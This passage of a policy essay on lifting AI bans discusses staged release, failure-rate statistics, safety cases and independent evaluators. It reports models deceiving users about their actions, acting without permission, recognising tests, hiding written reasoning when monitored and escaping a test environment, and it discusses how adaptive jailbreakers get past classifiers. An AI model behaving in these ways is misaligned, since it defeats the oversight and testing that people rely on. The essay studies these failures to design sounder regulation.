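With F = 99D, the highest acceptable risk is 1% if the ban would prevent all of the danger, 2% if half of the danger would arrive anyway, and 9% if nine tenths would. Scher and colleagues also anticipate that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project building superintelligence while the treaty is in force against the risk of ending the treaty and building it themselves.

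The calculation changes if the benefits leak too. People who reach a blocked chatbot through a VPN get both its help and its harms. If half of each leaks, the effects of D and F both halve and the acceptable risk stays at 1%. Leaks therefore justify a looser criterion only if they let through a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, as they would if the work moved to less careful developers.

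Leaks may also grow with time. In the model of AI agreements in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), if the leader pauses alone, a rival six months behind overtakes it after about 12 months. This is weak evidence of how long catching up would really take, because the 12 months is an assumption built into the model. Still, if a one-country ban stops restraining the most advanced developer after a period like that, a criterion that takes ten years to meet is of little use. Bringing in other countries may be a better response than accepting a higher risk, which would not make the technology any safer.

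### Writing a usable criterion

A developer can plan to meet a criterion only if the law states in advance what the ban covers, what will be measured, what result is required, who will assess it, which uses may resume early, and what would bring the ban back. The table compares the three proposals with Virginia's law.

| | Superintelligence statement | Draft treaty | Metzinger's moratorium | Virginia's law |
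|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing superintelligence | Large training runs and related research | Research that risks artificial consciousness | Police facial recognition |
| Measure | Expert opinion and public support | Track record, consensus and controls | Left to future research | True positive rate |
| Threshold | "Broad" and "strong" | Left open | Left open | 98%, but only "minimal" differences between groups |
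| Assessor | Not named | Not named among the conditions | Not named | NIST |
| Partial steps | None | Training limits can change | Gradual revision | A list of permitted uses |
| Reimposing the ban | Not covered | Not covered by the conditions | Extension beyond 2050 possible | Suppliers must renew their evidence every year |

A regulator can act on what it learns if it can lift a ban in steps and has grounds for reimposing it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds, in a mathematical model, that a regulator unsure what developers know should set a hard limit and tighten or loosen it as its beliefs change. Developers still need to know what evidence would change the limit so that they can plan for it.

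A complete criterion for lifting a ban on an image generator could be short. It might cover the developer's app, website and social network. A laboratory independent of the developer would try 2,000 secret prompts, and the tool would pass if no more than ten produced a sexualised image of a real person. After a pass, the tool could again generate images from text alone, and three months later it could also edit photographs. The ban would return if a monthly test found more than 20 such images, or if the developer changed the model without a new test. These numbers are invented, and a regulator would need to choose them by weighing F against D.

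For superintelligence, nobody has a comparable measurement, but a law could still define the consensus. It might name a panel of 100 scientists from many countries and require at least 90 of them to put the risk from a specified project below 1%. A project would still pass if 90 members put the risk at 0.5% and the other ten put it at 50%, although the panel's average estimate would be more than 5%. The law would need to specify whether the average must also be below 1%, or whether the majority must answer the dissenters' reasons in public.

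Conditions for reimposing the ban would offer little protection against a superintelligence that had already escaped control, so the protection would have to come from lifting the ban gradually. Regulators could raise the permitted size of training runs in stages, and state in advance what result at each stage would stop the next increase.

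## How can evidence of safety be gathered while a ban is in force?

The most direct evidence that a product is safe is a record of people using it without harm. A ban stops anyone from building that record, as New York's ban on facial recognition in schools did. Researchers must instead gather evidence from weaker systems, laboratory tests and limited trials. Tests that more closely resemble ordinary use reveal more, but they also expose more people to the danger.

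### Tests without users

The least risky option is to study models that already exist. Researchers could still examine how current models deceive users or evade monitors during a halt to new frontier models. While OpenAI's largest training run was on hold in August 2026, the company ran smaller-scale training and tests to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Such work can show how a fault arises and whether a remedy works on a small scale.

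The next model may still behave differently. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was more deceptive about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Anyone who judged it by the earlier model's results would have been too optimistic.

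Laboratory tests examine the banned system itself, and include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The EU's AI Act largely does not apply to such work, so a company can still study a forbidden product, but a ban on development would need an exemption to allow this. Testers can switch off safeguards and make dangerous requests thousands of times without harming anyone. A single failure proves that the system can misbehave, but a clean result shows only that it withstood the attacks the testers thought of.

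Laboratory containment can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

A supervised research exemption lets named researchers do what the ban forbids everyone else to do. A city that bans police facial recognition could, for example, let a university run the software on 1,000 closed cases and compare the results with what investigators eventually established. No officer would see the results, so the study could not lead to a wrongful arrest. It would measure false matches, for which Virginia's standard sets no limit, but it would not show how officers treat a match in a live investigation. For superintelligence, an exempt experiment might create the system the ban is meant to prevent. The draft treaty by Scher and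 colleagues therefore puts an upper limit on the training runs that inspectors may approve.

### Sandboxes and trials under the AI Act

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a regulator lets a company test a restricted or new product under agreed limits. Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one for AI, either alone or with other countries. The company agrees a plan with the authority and receives a report at the end, which it can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. The company remains liable for any damage, but the authority will not fine it for breaching the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

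Article 60 allows trials of certain high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, in real conditions outside a sandbox. A trial can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. The company needs the authority's approval and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. It must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

These provisions do little to help gather evidence about the practices that Article 5 bans. Article 60 expressly leaves those bans in place, and the rules on sandboxes contain no exemption from them. A sandbox is more useful where it is unclear whether a ban applies. For example, whether the new ban on intimate images covers an image generator can depend on whether its safeguards are reasonable, so a company could test its filters under supervision before release.

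The results of a sandbox or trial may not apply to the whole market. Companies choose whether to enter a sandbox, and careful ones are probably more willing to let a regulator watch. Consent can also skew a trial's results, since job applicants who agree to be assessed by an experimental hiring tool may differ from those who refuse.

### Vetted users and staged release

A developer can next release a system to users it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Honest experts will find mistakes that arise in ordinary work, but their use of the system reveals little about what criminals would do with it.

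The first such users are often the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared when employees used a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. The company concludes that releasing models in steps is valuable, which also suits its business. But because the company admits that its own tests missed something, its account is fairly strong evidence that laboratory tests are not enough.

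A staged release gives more people access in steps, with monitoring for harm at each step. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, the chance of at least one case occurring is 26% among 3,000 users and 95% among 30,000. Somebody also has to notice the harm and be able to stop it. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's internal monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

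### How many clean tests are enough?

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

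p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the tester can claim a rate below 0.1%, but no number of trials can support a claim that the rate is zero.

If a tool fails a few times in testing, the upper limit on its true failure rate is higher. The invented criterion for an image generator allows at most ten failures in 2,000 prompts. A tool that only just passed could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.85%. If users made 100,000 forbidden requests a day, it could produce up to about 850 forbidden images daily.

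By the same arithmetic, a safeguard that stops 99% of attacks may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked over 99% of attempts with one technique, so someone who used that technique repeatedly might still get through. But the company says that what got through was too vague to help an attacker.

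A real attacker's attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from earlier ones. A refusal can reveal which word triggered the filter, and the attacker then leaves that word out of the next attempt. Suppose that the chance of success is 1% on the first attempt and rises by one percentage point with each further attempt. The attacker then has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 18% if the chance had stayed at 1%.

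A safeguard that blocks 99% of attacks on average might let every technique through once in 100 attempts, or it might always fail against one technique in 100. A fixed list of test prompts gives the same score in both cases, but attackers share what works, and in the second case the safeguard is useless against anyone who reads about the successful technique. Testers should therefore also report how long skilled people took to get through when they were free to change their methods. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks. This brings in adaptive attackers, but a month with few submissions might only mean that few people tried.

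### Proving that a failure is rare

Self-driving cars show how quickly the number of trials needed grows. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show they were safe. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which matches the 3/n rule. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, less than 0.5% of the total needed.

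That figure assumes that the cars kill nobody. Kalra and Paddock estimate that if the cars do kill people, but at a rate 20% lower than human drivers, a study would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Common harms are much easier to measure. Two months of driving without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than human drivers'.

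They concluded that developers would have to add simulations, pilot studies and other methods, and that some uncertainty would remain even then. They also recommended regulation designed to be revised with experience. RAND's later *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared 500 scenarios and found that introducing the cars earlier could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time, because cars on the road would improve faster. That reasoning suits a technology whose failures are individual crashes, but it cannot justify learning from deployment when the first failure might be a catastrophe.

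A chatbot can answer 275 million test requests far sooner than cars can drive 275 million miles. The limit is how varied the requests are, because a million rewordings of one request are closer to a single trial than to a million. A failure rate measured on artificial requests also may not hold for real ones.

### Building a safety case

When testers cannot run enough trials, they have to combine test results with reasoning about how the system works. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it for decisions to develop a model as well as to release one. The table gives an invented example for an image generator.

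| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1% of attempts to make a sexualised image of a real person succeed |
| Argument | An image must get past two filters, one on the request and one on the finished picture. Each misses 5%, so together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |
| Evidence | Tests of each filter on 5,000 forbidden requests or pictures |
| Possible flaw | The two filters may miss the same things |

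A reviewer could check for this flaw by testing the second filter only on pictures whose requests got past the first. If it misses 40% of these, the filters together miss 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. The claim is then false, even though the test results for each filter were correct, because the argument combined them wrongly.

A safety case for a frontier model could run to hundreds of pages. Researchers at Anthropic think a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. They think a safety case should ideally show, in steps that others can check, that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit.

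On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending the method to training. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

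Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would also store records of what their agents did in a form nobody could alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release. However, every manager with a veto works for OpenAI, so these reviews are not independent.

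### How well a safety case survives review

The most detailed outside review of such a case concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google DeepMind model. The company had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked them.

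*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined DeepMind's published argument that Gemini lacked the abilities needed for scheming. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months. The paper reports that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on them, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that it lacked these abilities in real use.

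The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million within 45 minutes. These incidents show that one bad change by somebody with privileged access can cause severe harm, although both were accidents and so do not show how far a deliberate saboteur would get.

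DeepMind also left more basic gaps: it had not defined severe harm, specified which tools the model would have, or stated how long the case would hold. The missing time limit matters because developers are working to add some of the abilities that would undermine the argument, since those abilities also make a product more useful. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the case to decide on deployment, so unpublished documents may fill some gaps. They praise the company for publishing its argument and attribute the argument's weaknesses to the state of the field.

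The review took about four person-months. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra roughly a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a review that began when one model was released could still be running when the next model replaced that one. A regulator would have to either begin the review during development or make developers wait for it to finish.

### Why tests of AI can mislead

A model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, which makes the 3/n rule too generous. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share a of them. Only (1 − a)n tests then provide information, and the upper limit on its failure rate in real use becomes

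3 / ((1 − a)n).

| Clean tests | Limit if the model recognises none | Limit if it recognises half | Limit if it recognises 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's Astra reportedly recognised tests about half the time, which would only double the limit. But the formula assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical. If a model mainly recognises tests of its most dangerous abilities, perhaps because nobody can make those tests realistic, the clean results will mostly cover its less dangerous ones. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the Indian Express reports, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress.

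Reading a model's written reasoning can help, since a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch. But Astra wrote down less when told that somebody was reading, and OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Written reasoning that shows no sign of cheating is therefore weaker evidence than it was for earlier models. The September guidelines recommend hiding the reasoning from the software that scores a model in training, so that training does not reward the model for concealing its plans. OpenAI also uses classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity and so do not depend on what the model writes.

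Test results also go out of date when a developer changes the product. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new connection raises the risk. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover released models and, in some cases, models the company uses internally. A regulator should not assume that an update is at least as safe as the version tested, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor.

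### Who does the testing

A developer that tests its own system benefits if it passes, which may affect what it tests and publishes. Paying an outside auditor does not fully solve this. Under New York City's law on hiring tools, some employers paid for bias audits and then withheld them. Outsiders also cannot check some figures. OpenAI has published its models' scores for perplexity, the measure it proposes for a common capability limit, but nobody else can verify them because they come from its internal code, InfoCom reports.

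Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access to its models and records. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

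Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms make it hard for OpenAI to suppress a result entirely, but readers may learn that something is missing without learning what it is.

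The assessors have less access than an employee would. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter the people with the most worrying information. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

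Developers may also influence the tests by writing the standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi. Common tests would make results comparable, but a government could not treat the tests as independent unless it set its own pass mark.

### A model protocol

A law could require most of this evidence before a ban ends. The protocol below is for a hypothetical AI agent that operates companies' computers and that a government has banned for entering systems without permission. All the numbers are invented.

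Before testing starts, the regulator should publish what counts as a failure, how many tasks the agent must complete and how many attempts the developer gets. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. If its developer could repeat the test ten times and count only the best result, the chance of at least one run without a failure would be 40%. Every attempt should therefore go on a public register, including those the developer abandons.

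**Independent testers should have full access.** The regulator would choose the testers and pay them from a levy on developers. They could examine the model's weights, versions without safeguards, records of earlier tests, and internal messages, and could interview any employee in private. The test tasks would stay secret until the test is over. Testers would work on the developer's premises, since copying the weights elsewhere would increase the risk of theft. They would also review the developer's safety case and try to prove it wrong.

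**Relax the ban in stages.** The agent moves to the next stage only after a clean record at the last.

| Stage | Where the agent may work | Clean tasks required | Failure rate this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An isolated laboratory | 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 20 vetted companies | 30,000 | Below 0.01% |
| 3 | 500 companies | 300,000 | Below 0.001% |
| 4 | Any company | Continuous monitoring | Depends on use |

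These requirements are demanding. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, has only a 74% chance of passing the first stage. A regulator that finds this too harsh can allow a few failures and require more tasks. OpenAI's proposal also works in steps, with companies showing that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves open how the limits would be enforced.

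**Incident reporting.** The developer and its customers must report every unauthorised action to the regulator within 24 hours, and employees can report directly without telling the company. The regulator publishes the totals alongside the number of tasks, because ten incidents in 1,000 tasks is a much higher rate than ten in a million. Open reporting can also reveal harms that the tests weren't designed to detect, as it did with breast implants.

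**The ban should return automatically** after a serious incident, a missed report or an untested update, putting the agent back at the first stage without a new political decision. The developer can appeal, but the restriction stays in force during the appeal. If officials had to decide each time, they would face the strongest pressure to delay when the most companies depended on the agent.

Automatic return matters because an agent that passes the early tests could still fail many times in the next stage. After n clean tasks, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a stage with k times as many tasks could produce up to 3k failures. In the example, each stage is ten times larger than the last, so there could be about 30 failures. If the second stage runs 1,000 tasks a day and the true failure rate is 0.1%, the agent will fail about once a day. A regulator that stops it within a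 day of the first failure would see one or two failures instead of 30.

Stopping after the first failure is good enough when the failure is minor, such as an agent reading the wrong files. If the first failure could be a catastrophe, the 3/n rule would never allow a larger stage, because even another stage of the same size could bring three failures. The decision to expand would then have to rest on the parts of the safety case that do not depend on counting failures, such as proof that the system cannot reach anything it could damage.
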